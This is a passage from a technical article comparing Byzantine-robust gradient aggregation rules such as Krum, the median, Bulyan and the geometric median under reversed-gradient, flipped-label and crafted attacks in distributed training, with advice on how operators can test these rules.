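The same reasoning gives the noise level at which Krum starts choosing the reversed vectors. We measure noise by ρ, the squared length of the noise in one honest gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. By our calculation, the threshold for ρ is about 0.1 if the reversed vectors are a tenth as long as the honest average, 0.4 if they are equally long, and 50 if they are ten times as long. With six Byzantine workers out of 20, the first two thresholds rise to about 0.5 and 1.8. Noise in training often exceeds these levels, so Krum can fail even when the Byzantine share is well below one half.

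According to Xie and colleagues, this is also why Krum passed the original tests by Blanchard and colleagues, which used very long reversed vectors. A check that uses only very long vectors can therefore make Krum look safe.

### Damage that outlasts the attack

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested vectors that stay close to the honest ones overall. On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 workers Byzantine, Krum's accuracy was 33 percent lower after 1,000 epochs, and the medoid produced no useful model. (The paper calls the medoid "GeoMed", so this result does not apply to the true geometric median.)

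On handwritten digits, the attack stopped after 50 epochs, but the model did not recover under either rule in the next 950. It had reached a region of poor solutions and did not leave it during ordinary training. Large random gradients do not cause this lasting harm under Krum, because Krum never selects them.

The learning rate also affected the outcome. With nine of 39 workers Byzantine, Krum and the medoid failed on the digits at an initial rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack but learned more slowly than necessary.

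Bulyan matched the average of the honest workers on both tasks. It uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors (21 here), then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. The second step removes a large error in a single parameter, which Krum alone would miss. Bulyan needs at least 39 workers to tolerate nine Byzantine ones, so it could not have run in the test with 18.

### Workers with wrong labels

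A worker can send harmful gradients without knowing the honest ones. Yin and colleagues gave some workers wrong labels for the handwritten digits, replacing each label y with 9 − y. These workers then computed their gradients as usual.

| Model and workers | Average, no faults | Average, with faults | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 faulty | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
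| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 faulty | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

With only two faulty workers out of 40, averaging lost 11 points. Two random vectors, each as long as the true gradient, would have added noise of about 3.5 percent of that length to the average, which would hardly affect training. Wrong labels do more harm because they consistently push the model towards the same mistakes. As the model learns, the honest workers' gradients also tend to shrink, while the wrong labels keep producing large ones.

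The median and the trimmed mean recovered most of the lost accuracy in the simple model. In the convolutional network, the median still ended 7 points below fault-free training and the trimmed mean 4 points below. The paper gives one accuracy per setting without a measure of spread, so the 0.3-point difference between the two rules in the simple model is weak evidence that either rule is better.

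In another test, one of ten workers trained on random labels, and each worker trained a complete model before sending it to the server once. Averaging the models reduced accuracy from 91.8 to 83.7 percent, while taking the median gave 89.0 percent. Random labels therefore differ from random gradients, because they consistently train a model to treat the image as unrelated to the digit.

The median's good results against flipped labels are consistent with its failures against reversed gradients. Xie and colleagues think the flipped labels very likely produced values both above and below the honest ones, and such values largely cancel in the median.

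### The 2026 Muon experiments

In their 2026 study of robust Muon, Malinovsky and colleagues trained a larger network, the 11-million-parameter image network ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 using 25 workers with very different data. Five workers were Byzantine in the runs with attacks. All the rules below used momentum, random pairs and Muon updates, and the figures are averages over five seeds.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed honest average | Reversed, a tenth as long | Copies of one honest worker |
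|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.2% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| Geometric median | 88.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| Median | 70.3% | 28.0% | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Krum | 54.9% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 46.7% |

The plain average came first in every column. When five of the 25 vectors are reversed copies of the honest average, the plain average shrinks to 0.6 times the honest one, or 0.78 times if the copies are a tenth as long. Muon rescales its updates, so this shrinkage has little effect. These attacks are too mild to show that a robust rule is worth using, but they show how much discarding honest gradients hurts when workers have different data.

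Without pairing, nearest-neighbour mixing raised the median's accuracy from 19–30 percent to 67–85 percent under the same three attacks.

Under a stronger attack, the geometric median did better than the plain average, reversing their earlier order. In each round, the attacker tried four candidate vectors on the geometric median and sent the one that did the most harm to the update. Accuracy still fell further with the plain average, from 88.7 to 10.0 percent, which is no better than guessing. With the geometric median, it fell from 88.1 to 36.5 percent. A loss of more than 50 points is hardly protection, and Malinovsky and colleagues say that it rules out a general claim of security.

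More momentum did not always help against crafted gradients. Under another directed attack on the geometric median, accuracy rose from 73.4 percent without momentum to 82.7 percent with β = 0.7, then fell to 74.0 percent with β = 0.9 and 51.0 percent with β = 0.97.

These accuracies are averages over the ten classes, so they can be high even when the model does badly on one class. In the β = 0.9 run of the main experiment, the average was 74.0 percent, but accuracy on the worst class was only 25.1 percent. An operator who cares about every class should also record the lowest per-class accuracy.

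The amount of harm also depends on the task. When five of 25 workers used a stronger version of the directed attack, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 30.4 percent. The same attack by two of nine workers training a small language model raised its per-byte perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, only from 1.875 to 1.938.

### The case for testing with random gradients

Random gradients are still a sensible first test for an operator mainly concerned about faulty hardware, because a broken chip's errors aren't tailored to the other workers' gradients or to the aggregation rule. Xie and colleagues describe the omniscient attack as hard to carry out in practice, and they recommend the median even though it failed in that test.

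The random test also takes little compute and is easy to repeat. Its only settings are the share of workers that send random gradients and the scale of those gradients, and the same senders can test every rule. Crafted gradients must be designed for the rule they target. The attack on the geometric median required four extra aggregations per round and covered only four of the countless vectors an attacker could send.

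If a rule fails against random gradients even though the server had a correct f and a suitable learning rate, it isn't safe against Byzantine workers, because they can send random gradients too. Passing the test shows only that the rule copes with errors that have no consistent direction.

However, El Mhamdi and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't need to spy on the honest workers, because it can estimate the true gradient from its own data. Directed errors can also arise without an attacker, for example from a mislabelled batch or a bug that reverses a sign. An operator who trusts every participant should therefore still run one test with wrong labels and another with reversed gradients. If outsiders can join, the operator should test both long and short reversed gradients, because Krum can withstand long ones and still fail against short ones.
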